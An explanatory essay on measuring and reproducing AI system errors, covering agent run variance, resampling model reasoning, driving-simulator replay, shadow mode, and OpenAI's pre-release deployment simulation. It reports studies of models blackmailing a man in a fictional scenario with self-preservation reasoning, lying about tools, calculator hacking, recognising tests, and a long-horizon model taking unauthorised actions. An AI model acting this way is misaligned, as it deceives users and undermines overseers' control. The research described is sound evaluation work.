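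Removing the model's randomness didn't make agents that operate computers reliable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran three smaller agents at zero temperature with batch-invariant kernels. Two became more reliable and one became less so, but all three still solved some tasks in some runs and not in others. One succeeded in 29% of individual runs but solved only about 20% of the tasks three times out of three. The remaining variation presumably came from the computer the agents were operating, where a window may open a moment later in one run than in another.

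Some failures that look random have a trigger that people can find. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the desktop, the share of tasks solved on all three runs fell from 61% to 56% for an agent using Anthropic's Claude. When they rewrote vague instructions to spell out what counted as success, the GPT-5 agent's share rose from 45% to 58%. Part of that gain may have come from the rewriting itself, which drew on the program that marks the tasks. Still, the gain suggests that the agent had been guessing what the user meant, and guessing differently from run to run. "Fails when the instruction has two readings" is a good catalogue entry, even if nobody can predict on which runs the agent will choose the wrong reading.

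### How much of the error is random

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's error into a consistent part, called bias, and a random part, called variance. Error incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

The arithmetic is simplest with squared error. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, a model that solves a task in 90% of runs has an average error of 0.10, because each success has an error of 0 and each failure an error of 1. The model's average result is 0.9, which misses the target of 1 by 0.1, so the squared bias is 0.01. The other 0.09 of the 0.10 is variance, so the error incoherence is 90%. For a model that solves the task in 10% of runs, the error is 0.90 and the variance is still 0.09, so the error incoherence is 10%.

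| Share of runs that succeed | Outcome consistency | Squared error | Part due to variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

On a single pass-or-fail task, error incoherence calculated this way always equals the success rate, so a high figure may only mean that the model is good at the task and its few failures are flukes. The measure is more informative when two sets of runs have similar accuracy, because it then distinguishes failures that recur on the same tasks from failures scattered across many.

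Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about how an AI should behave. They collected at least 30 answers to nearly every question. The main results for multiple-choice questions use a measure of error based on probabilities, but squared error gave a similar pattern.

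The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This could have been because harder questions need longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The two groups were about equally accurate, but variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer group.

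This is good evidence that length matters apart from difficulty, but it doesn't prove that long reasoning causes the incoherence. The models determined the length of their own answers, and a model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong. When the researchers raised the limit on how much a model could reason, error incoherence fell slightly. For the multiple-choice questions, they changed the worked examples in the prompt from one answer to the next, so some of the variance came from different inputs and would not appear in a strict re-run.

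Within the Qwen3 family, error incoherence fell with model size on easy questions, but on the hardest it stayed level or rose unevenly. If the same holds for today's much larger models, errors on long and difficult jobs will be among the least likely to recur when an engineer reruns the job.

### Cataloguing a random error as a rate

Optimists can accept all of this and answer that a catalogue can include errors that recur only some of the time and list how often they occur, as a medicine's leaflet does with side effects. People are inconsistent too, as the fingerprint examiners were when they saw the same prints again, and a machine's error rate is far easier to measure. An examiner who judged the same pair of prints hundreds of times would come to remember them, but an engineer can run a model that many times on the same input, and each run starts with no record of the earlier ones unless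 somebody has given the model a memory.

The number of runs needed to see an error again depends on how rare it is. If an error has a 2% chance of occurring in each run, the chance of missing it in *n* runs is 0.98ⁿ. This drops below 5% at *n* = 149, so an engineer needs about 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. Five runs, the number that Rabanser and colleagues used, would miss it about nine times out of ten. An error that occurs once in 10,000 runs would take about 30,000 runs, which requires little computing for a short question but a lot for an agent that works for hours on each task.

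The same calculation applies to repairs. If an engineer tries to fix the 2% error and then sees 149 runs without it, the error has either gone or become rarer. A single clean run is almost no evidence of a fix, since 98% of runs were clean before it. Partial repairs are harder to confirm. The engineer would need more than 2,000 runs of each version to have a good chance of showing that a fix had cut the rate from 2% to 1%.

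Random errors can also be easier to fix than consistent ones. If a model gets a question right in 90% of runs, and the runs are independent, taking the majority answer from five runs cuts the error rate from 10% to just under 1%. If the model makes the same error every time, the majority answer will still be wrong. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several answers reduced error incoherence. But this method works only for answers, not for actions such as cancelling an order, which an agent can't repeat five times to compare the results.

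An error rate in the catalogue predicts how many of the next thousand runs will go wrong, but not which ones. It also applies only to the set-up in which it was measured. The reasoning model's scores on the 30 mathematics problems changed with the type and number of GPUs, so an error rate from a developer's test machine may not hold on the servers customers use.

Repeated runs also make the "what if" test workable, but it takes many of them. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, decide whether to interview job candidates whose résumés differed only in the name. They ran each prompt 100 times and picked out eight on which the answers varied. On average, the model said yes to these in 46% of runs. At that rate, one run with each of two names would give different decisions about half the time even if the name had no effect. With 100 runs for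 each name, an investigator would have a good chance of detecting only gaps of about 20 percentage points or more, and with 500 runs, gaps of about nine or more. Even so, Mullainathan and Bertrand had to work for months before they had their first data point.

### Restarting from the middle of a task

Engineers can also rerun a model many times from any point in its written reasoning. Macar and colleagues did this to find out which reasoning steps influence what the model does.

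In one experiment, Macar and colleagues used a fictional scenario in which a model working as an agent discovers a man's affair and can blackmail him with it. They collected 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four models. Some of these runs contained sentences about self-preservation, such as a statement that the model's survival came before other ethical considerations. Anyone reading the log would probably take self-preservation for the motive. They went back to the point just before each of these sentences, had the model continue from there 100 times, and compared how often the runs with and without the sentence ended in blackmail.

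At first, every type of sentence seemed about equally important, because a model often expressed the same idea again a few lines later, so removing it once had little effect. The researchers then kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the reasoning altogether. Removing self-preservation this way made almost no difference to the outcome. Sentences that set out a plan, such as sending the man a threatening email, had a larger effect. A catalogue entry that gave self-preservation as the cause would have been wrong, or at least badly incomplete, and no one could have discovered this from the log alone.

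The method can also trace an influence that the reasoning never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a run in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, added the first sentence of that reasoning, and had the model finish it 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they included more of the reasoning, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had worked by slightly biasing many steps. Maier's participants didn't mention the swinging cord either, but Maier couldn't restart their reasoning partway through and have them finish it 100 times.

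Resampling has limits even in a machine. *Thought Anchors* (2025), an earlier study of the same kind, found that some sentences come back almost unchanged however often the model rewrites them, because the preceding text allows few alternatives. The investigator then has few examples of what would have happened without the sentence. Macar and colleagues also found that writing in a replacement by hand is a poor substitute, since sentences the models would not have produced themselves often had little effect on what they wrote next. Resampling also requires access to the model's full reasoning and the ability to make it continue from a chosen point. This was possible in the blackmail experiment because anyone can download all four models it used.

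Restarting is simplest when the model has only written text. If an agent cancelled an order before the point where the engineer wants to restart, the engineer also has to restore the order database to its state at that point.

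## Whether replayed situations and silent running predict errors in use

An engineer can restart an agent partway through a task by restoring a database. People's behaviour is harder to reproduce, because they respond to what the machine does. A recording of a street or a conversation contains people's responses to whoever was in control at the time. Once the system under test does something different, the recording no longer shows what would have happened.

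Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with another car 20 metres behind it at the same speed. A pedestrian is walking towards the kerb. Three seconds into the recording, the driverless car brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The driver behind takes one second to react, brakes equally hard and stops five metres behind the driverless car.

Engineers then replay the scene to a new version of the software, which recognises the danger sooner and brakes two seconds earlier. The recorded car behind still does not brake until four seconds in, so it hits the car in front at full speed after 3.8 seconds. A real driver with the same one-second reaction time would have stopped five metres short again. The test ends in a crash, although the new software drove better than the old.

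Replay can also hide errors. If a recorded driver slowed down to let the car merge, the replayed driver will slow down in the same way even if new software hesitates for two seconds, whereas a real driver might have closed the gap.

### Traffic that reacts

In log replay, the tested software controls one car in a simulated copy of a recorded scene, and every other road user moves exactly as logged. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) took 2,636 scenes from real driving and made the car depart from its log for eight seconds, for example by slowing down, changing lane or taking a different turn. With the other vehicles on replay, the car collided with at least one of them in 83% of the scenes. The researchers had chosen manoeuvres that would cause a conflict unless somebody reacted, so an ordinary set of replay tests would contain far fewer false crashes.

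The alternative is simulated traffic that reacts, usually controlled by a neural network trained on recorded driving. Zhang and colleagues tried six such networks on the same scenes. Under log replay, other vehicles were at fault in 0.98 collisions per scene. Four of the networks cut this to about 0.14 or 0.15, and the worst cut it to 0.62.

Even 0.14 collisions per scene is about one in every seven scenes, and all of these come from faults in the simulated traffic. The three networks that best reproduced recorded traffic had only about 0.01 such collisions per scene when they controlled every vehicle, including the test car, but the rate rose more than tenfold when the test car departed from the planned motion. A traffic simulator can therefore look very realistic and still fail where engineers most need it, when the software under test behaves unusually.

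Some researchers prefer log replay for this reason. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) describes driving software that was trained in simulation among vehicles that react to it, but tested with log replay so that errors by the simulated traffic don't affect its score. With log replay, engineers know exactly what the other vehicles will do, but they have to discard crashes like the one in the braking example.

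Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, checked whether the choice of test changes which software scores best. They compared published scores for eight driving systems on two virtual tests. In one, a four-second plan is scored against replayed traffic. In the other, the system drives whole routes among vehicles that react. The systems ranked in nearly the same order on both tests, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical order.

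The collision part of the replay score predicted the full-route score much less well, with a correlation of 0.45. All eight systems had collision scores between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100, so there was little difference between them. The system with the best collision score came third overall in the replay test but fifth on the full routes, where it lost points for driving too slowly. Because the full-route score combines slowness with crashes, and only eight systems were tested, the low correlation does not prove that replay is bad at predicting crashes. A catalogue also needs to record which situations each system gets wrong, and an engineer could not learn that from even a perfect ranking.

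A short replay also starts from a position that a competent driver put the car in. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives this as one reason open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree. Software that drifts ten centimetres towards the kerb loses almost no points on a test that returns the car to the middle of the lane for the next scene. On a real road, it has to continue from its new position, and it may have had little training in driving from there.

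### Rebuilding what the cameras would have seen

Software that steers by camera needs pictures as well as the positions of other vehicles. If it steers half a metre to the left of the recorded car's path, it needs a picture from a place where no camera was. Engineers can draw the scene with ordinary computer graphics or rebuild it from the recorded pictures. A common rebuilding method, Gaussian splatting, represents a street as a huge number of soft coloured blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the photographs. A computer can then draw the blobs from a new viewpoint.

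*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) compared a real drive with two simulated versions, one drawn by an ordinary simulator and one using images rebuilt by Gaussian splatting. In the real drive, a neural network steered a research car at 20 km/h along 450 metres of a residential street in Munich and completed all three runs. With the ordinary simulator's images, the same network failed all three runs in the first quarter of the route, twice by leaving the road and once by hitting a car. With the rebuilt images, it completed all three.

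The ordinary simulator had produced three false alarms. An engineer who trusted it would have catalogued a steering error that the network did not make on the real street. The rebuilt version did not reproduce the real drive faithfully either. The simulated car was outside the reference driving corridor for 67% of the measured points, by about half a metre on average, which is a lot on a street narrowed by parked cars. The test covered one street and had no moving traffic.

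Moving vehicles are harder to rebuild because a recording often shows only one side of them. If the simulated vehicle turns, a side that nobody filmed comes into view and may look like a smear. In *RECAST*, Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects the result. They ran the same driving software in rebuilt scenes where one other vehicle cut in, approached head-on or stood facing the car. The software avoided a collision in 12 of 54 runs (22%) with the usual reconstruction, and in 34 of 54 (63%) when they replaced the other vehicle with a complete three-dimensional model generated from a single picture.

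The scenarios, the other vehicle's programmed movements and the driving software were the same in both sets of runs, so the difference came from how one vehicle was drawn. Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the situations on a real road. The second figure is probably closer to how the software would drive there, but how close is unknown.

### How well simulators match each other and the road

Engineers often use a fast, simple simulator to try many situations and a slow, detailed one to check the interesting ones. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator, using two driving systems that also run on real research vehicles. The two simulators gave the same pass-or-fail result in 78.5% of scenarios for one system and 62.3% for the other.

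Most of that agreement was on passes. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios, and the simple ones missed most of the failures that the detailed ones found. The simple simulators give the driving software the exact position of every obstacle, so they can't reveal errors in recognising obstacles. Sorokin and colleagues also took a sample of tests that had passed in the simple simulator and reran them in the detailed one, where 20% of the emergency-braking tests and 16% of the motorway tests failed.

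A detailed simulator can be wrong too, and two simulators can agree without either matching the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real driving, which engineers call the reality gap. It distinguishes two kinds of mismatch. In a false alarm, the car fails only in simulation, and engineers waste time on an error that doesn't occur on the road. In false confidence, the car passes in simulation but fails on the road, so a real error is missing from the catalogue.

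Few of the studies showed how often either happens. Some direct comparison between simulation and reality was made in 132 of them, but the most common measurements concerned sensors, such as how well software detected objects in simulated pictures. Only 34 studies reported safety outcomes such as collisions or near misses. More realistic pictures may not change how a car drives, while a tiny timing error can turn a near miss into a crash. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore call for tests that run the same software through matching situations in simulation and on a real vehicle, and publish how often the two verdicts differ in each direction.

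In 2021 Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and replaced one of the vehicles in each with a simulated car running its software. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the vehicle that had started it. When it replaced the other vehicle, it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle struck the Waymo car from behind and the outcome was no better.

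The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because software that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights avoids many such crashes by design. The second result needed a better comparison. In 2022, Waymo researchers modelled an unimpaired driver who never looks away from the danger, then tested this driver and Waymo's software in reconstructed crashes that someone else had started. The modelled driver prevented 62.5% of the crashes and the software prevented 75%.

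Later figures from real roads also favour Waymo, including the lower crash rate that IIHS reported. But errors that only the software makes won't appear in a collection of crashes caused by people. Waymo tests new software in simulation before releasing it, but the August 2025 release made its cars drive away from stopped school buses. Waymo has not said whether its simulated tests included a car waiting for a bus.

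### Running silently on real roads and in hospitals

Shadow mode avoids the reality gap because the silent software runs on live sensor data while a human or the old software drives. Storing everything would take too much space, so engineers write triggers, which are rules for saving a few seconds of data when something looks wrong. One trigger might save a clip when the silent software would have braked hard and the driver did not. The car sends the clip to the company, where people or other programs work out which response was right.

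In a 2021 conference talk, Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's work on AI, described how the company used silent running as it prepared to drop radar and rely on cameras. Engineers wrote 221 triggers for collecting video clips. One fired when the software registered the car ahead as slowing sharply but the driver did not brake, and another when radar and camera readings did not match. Tesla repeated the cycle of silent running, collecting clips and retraining seven times, and ended up with a million ten-second videos.

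The software may disagree with the driver without being wrong. The driver may have been texting, or there may have been two good ways to pass a parked van. The software and the driver can also make the same error, and a trigger that compares them will not fire. Somebody therefore has to judge the clips. Predictions are easier to judge than choices. Karpathy had earlier described a silent program that predicted when a car in the next lane would cut in, and the next few seconds of video showed whether it did. But if the software would have swerved and the driver did not, no later video can show how the swerve would have ended.

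The same limit applies to errors that build up. The path that silent software plans can drift, but the software doesn't control the car, so it never has to recover from its own mistakes. Seven rounds of silent running did not end phantom braking at Tesla. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking in the company's 2021 and 2022 models, some of which were built without radar. Nobody has shown that the change to cameras caused the complaints, and Karpathy had given false braking under bridges as a reason for abandoning radar.

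Hospitals have an advantage here because the correct diagnosis often becomes known later. In 2022, Kwong and colleagues at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto reported a silent trial of a program that uses ultrasound images of babies with swollen kidneys to estimate whether a blockage is causing the swelling. In tests on old records, the program had an AUC of 0.90. AUC is the chance that the program gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen baby with a blockage than to one without. When the team ran the program on new patients without showing doctors the results, its AUC fell to 0.50, which is no better than chance.

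The silent trial also helped the team find out why. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was blocked, and the format of the images had changed. After the team corrected for these differences, the program scored between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials. These findings make good catalogue entries because they include triggers and a remedy, and no baby received worse treatment while the team collected them. A hospital could also ask a junior doctor to write down a silent diagnosis for every patient, but few doctors would keep it up for months.

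A silent trial does not show what doctors will do once they can see the program's scores. They may trust a wrong score over their own judgement, or ignore a right one. If they operate early because of a high score, the hospital also cannot observe what would have happened without the early operation, which would have shown whether the score was right.

### Replaying conversations to a new language model

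Replaying recorded conversations with a new language model raises the same problem as the car in the braking example. If the new model answers a user's question differently from the old one, the next message in the recording still replies to the old answer. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe Deployment Simulation, a method they developed at OpenAI that stops the recording before this mismatch can occur and tests one reply at a time.

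The researchers start with a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, after software has removed identifying details. They cut each one after a message from the user, and the model that OpenAI plans to release writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. Another model then follows fixed instructions to check the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast of how often that kind will occur in use. After the release, they apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

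The method resembles shadow mode, since the new model responds to real situations and nobody acts on its replies. But it doesn't need a human answer for comparison, because the labelling model judges each reply directly. The labelling model can make errors too, and if it misses a kind of misbehaviour both before and after the release, the forecast will still look accurate.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they made forecasts for 20 categories. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate, and most of the rest concerned dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. They revised these forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results, and made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight.

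### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would therefore be about 7 or 15. The table shows some of the best and worst results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
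|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would become much rarer, but it became about three times as common, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

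OpenAI's usual tests use difficult prompts, taken from real conversations, that led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared these tests with the simulation on nine categories of harmful content over three releases. In 13 of the 27 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). Three of the six misses with the difficult prompts were for extremism, where no model had given an unsafe answer in the tests, so the tests could not predict any change. Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

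A much simpler method, assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, would have done about as well overall. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Three behaviours account for nearly all of the difference between the two methods. The simulation did much better on lying about tools, but its loss on made-up facts almost exactly cancelled that gain, and it also did worse on calculator hacking.

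The simulation did better on the categories that changed most. Of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted eight more accurately than the assumption of no change did. Developers most want warning of these large changes. But nobody knows before the release which categories will change, so a developer who sees an alarming forecast has to decide whether to believe it.

### Where the errors came from

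A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulation does not reproduce how the model runs in ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by having GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own release. A faithful simulation would have produced the same rates as real use.

The simulated and real rates did not match for the behaviours with the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the mismatch arose because they generated the replies with different software from the set-up that serves ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this. Rounding differences between servers can also change individual answers, but they probably matter less for a rate measured over many thousands of replies.

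For the typical category, the error rate varied more from week to week while a single model was in use than between one release and the next. Some of that variation came from changes OpenAI made to the model's instructions, so an error rate in the catalogue can go out of date even when the model stays the same.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on things outside the conversation. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and it would be reckless to let an untested model repeat them on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools. They gave the simulating model the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services.

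To check the result, they showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time when all of these aids were used, which is close to guessing, compared with only 11.6% without them. But a simulated response can be convincing and still be wrong, so the rates of misbehavior are better evidence. When GPT-5.4 repeated about 120,000 of its own runs with OpenAI staff, it misbehaved at rates similar to the real ones.

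The method also can't find errors that its sample doesn't contain. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. An error that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million, however faithful the simulation. There has been little opportunity to test the audit for new kinds of misbehaviour, because the researchers know of only one that appeared in ChatGPT during the period, calculator hacking, which arrived with GPT-5.1. The audit would have caught it before release, but the researchers already knew what it was when they tried this.

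### Whether the model knows it is a test

Pilots in a simulator expect an emergency, and a language model may likewise recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If the model behaves better as a result, its test results will make it look safer than it is.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to read transcripts and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. Across six groups of conventional tests, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% as tests. These were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled were from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

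A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about how somebody might be overseeing or grading it. They found such thoughts in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones. The figure was 62% in tests designed to tempt a model into scheming against its developers and 76% in tests of whether it would cheat at a task.

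These results make it unlikely that GPT-5.2 behaved better in the simulation because it had noticed a test. They can't rule this out for every model, since a model may not write down everything that influences it. The results also apply to ordinary conversations, which rarely give a model an opportunity to sabotage its developers. A test for sabotage has to include one, so developers still need invented situations for such rare and serious errors, and models recognise those easily.

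### Testing from outside with public conversations

Only the developer has recent private conversations, so outsiders can't repeat these forecasts. Williams and colleagues tested a substitute, WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. They had three GPT-5 models each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat rates correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

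That is useful for a rough check but too weak for fine comparisons. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports much larger prediction errors for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agents, such as lying about tools. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools. The conversations still drew out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly the rate seen in real use, although nobody in 2023 could have been trying to provoke it.

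Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When the researchers hid it from the labelling model, the average error for dishonest and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI could measure these errors only because it had private results to compare with the public ones. An auditor who used WildChat on another company's model would not know how large the errors were.

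### Turning incidents into tests

Some errors appear only when a system does real work for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work on a problem for hours or days without help. It took actions that its users had not authorised and OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed, while a limited number of staff were using it under monitoring. The model often kept trying when it met an obstacle, whereas earlier models tended to give up. Its individual steps could look acceptable even when the whole sequence was not.

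OpenAI suspended access and used the incidents to build new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. Airlines similarly began to train crews for high-altitude stalls after the Air France crash. In both cases, somebody had to notice an error in real use before anyone could write the test.

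To check the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model through them again. It says the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. It then restored limited access and reported no serious safeguard failures in the following weeks. OpenAI also says that when models improved on tests built from real incidents, they behaved more safely in use. It does not give the number of situations or the rates before and after, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was.

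According to a footnote, the model may not repeat its original action in a replay, because its output is partly random and the recreated situation is imperfect. If the retrained model doesn't repeat the action, the retraining may have worked, or the model may just have happened to do something else this time. To tell which, the engineer has to replay the situation many times to both the retrained model and the old one, to compare how often each repeats the action. The engineer has to run the old model without the new safeguards, somewhere it can do no harm.

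## Whether deliberate search finds the errors that matter

Building tests from incidents is slow when the errors are rare. Suppose a machine fails once in every million trials, and engineers want to estimate that rate to within 10%. If they run *n* random trials and the failure rate is *p*, they can expect *np* failures, and their estimate will typically be off by a fraction of about 1/√(*np*). To reduce this to 10%, they need about 100 failures, which takes about 100 million trials.

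Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, wanted an error below 5% for behaviours as rare as one in 100,000. They needed 500 examples of each, so they had a very small language model write a billion short answers. Gathering enough evidence takes longer with cars. Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026), in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, cite an estimate that a driverless car would have to cover more than 11 billion miles to show that it is as safe as a human driver. Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week in late 2025. At that rate, covering the distance would take about a century, and the software would change many times in that period.

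### Making the environment an opponent

Adaptive stress testing replaces random trials with a program, called the solver, that searches for failures. In a driving simulator, the solver controls whatever the car does not, such as pedestrians, other vehicles and sensor noise. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a repeated cycle in which the solver chooses the environment's next action and the simulator carries it out. After the car responds, the simulator reports how likely the action was and whether a failure has occurred. The solver converts this into a score and learns over many runs which sequences of actions score best.

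The solver loses points for improbable actions, so it scores best with failures that could plausibly happen. Suppose a simulated pedestrian causes a crash by sprinting into the road, which has a probability of one in 10,000. The solver could also cause a crash with three mild oddities in a row, such as a pause, a step back and a blurred camera image, each with a probability of one in ten. Their combined probability is one in 1,000, so they score better than the sprint. An engineer imagining a dangerous pedestrian would probably think of the sprint rather than this sequence.

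The solver can also learn from runs that don't end in failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes the usual scheme, in which the solver loses more points the further such a run was from a failure. A run in which a pedestrian passes one metre from the car therefore scores better than one in which the pedestrian passes five metres away. Engineers have to make this penalty large enough that the solver doesn't get its best score by having everybody walk normally.

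Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used the method to find the most likely ways for a prototype collision-avoidance system to let two aircraft come dangerously close. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars, where a solver based on a neural network found likelier failures than an older kind of solver, and did so more efficiently. Lee also describes a version that looks for situations in which one system fails and another doesn't, which engineers could use to compare new software with the old before a release. It might have caught a change like Waymo's August 2025 update, but only if the simulation had included a school bus.

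### Loading the dice and correcting for it

The most likely failure is useful to know, but it doesn't give the overall failure rate, which engineers can estimate with importance sampling. They make dangerous situations more common in the test than in reality, then weight each failure to correct for this. A failure in situation *x* gets a weight of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the situation's probability in reality and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of tests.

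Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in one of every 1,000 encounters and gently in the rest. The driving software fails in a tenth of the hard stops and in none of the gentle ones, so its true failure rate is one in 10,000. Random testing would take about a million trials to estimate this rate to within 10%. Engineers can instead make half of the test stops hard and give each failure a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, which is the real share of hard stops divided by their share in the tests. In 2,000 tests, they get about 1,000 hard stops and 100 failures. The weights add up to about 0.2, and dividing by 2,000 gives the true rate of one in 10,000 with a five-hundredth as many tests.

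The example works because the engineers guessed correctly where the danger was. Suppose the software also fails in one of every 10,000 gentle stops. Nearly all real stops are gentle, so the true failure rate is about two in 10,000. The 1,000 gentle stops in the test have only about a 10% chance of including such a failure, so the engineers will usually miss it and report half the true rate. If the test does include one, its weight is about 2, and the estimate jumps to about 11 in 10,000. The method is right on average over many tests, but a single test gives one of these two wrong answers.

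A good guess can greatly reduce the testing needed. In a 2023 *Nature* study, Shuo Feng and colleagues surrounded a driverless car with simulated vehicles that behaved normally most of the time but made a dangerous move at selected moments. They trained a neural network to pick those moments, using only the parts of earlier runs in which something dangerous could have happened. After weighting the crashes, they could estimate the car's crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary simulated traffic.

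Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to language models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They make a less safe copy of a model by adjusting its internal numbers as it runs, collect harmful answers from the copy, and calculate how likely the original model was to write each one. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. With 500 samples, they could estimate the probability of a harmful answer when it was around one in 10,000.

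Angell and colleagues' results also show that testing each harmful request once can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes comply with. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave its single most probable answer to each. When they collected 10,000 randomly drawn answers to each request, the model complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

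### Searching around real crashes

Engineers still have to choose which situations to simulate, and they can start from records of human crashes. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) builds a test from the most common type among 143 two-car crashes in China, the rear-end collision. Each scenario is set on a straight, dry road in clear daylight and is defined by four numbers: the speeds of the two cars, the gap between them, and how sharply the front car slows down. Varying these numbers in small steps over ranges taken from the crashes gave 60,480 scenarios. Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, controlled the rear car.

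Zhou's search program changes the numbers in a scenario a little, runs the new scenario, and continues from it if the cars came closer to colliding. Sometimes it continues from a safer scenario instead, so that it doesn't keep producing variations on one crash. In 11,000 tests, 23% of its scenarios ended in a crash, compared with 4.4% of scenarios chosen at random.

Zhou calculates that the search found 97% of the crash scenarios, but this counts only those that at least one of four competing methods had found. In the random tests, 4.37% of scenarios ended in a crash. At that rate, about 2,640 of the 60,480 scenarios would. The search found about 2,530, so it probably did find nearly all of them.

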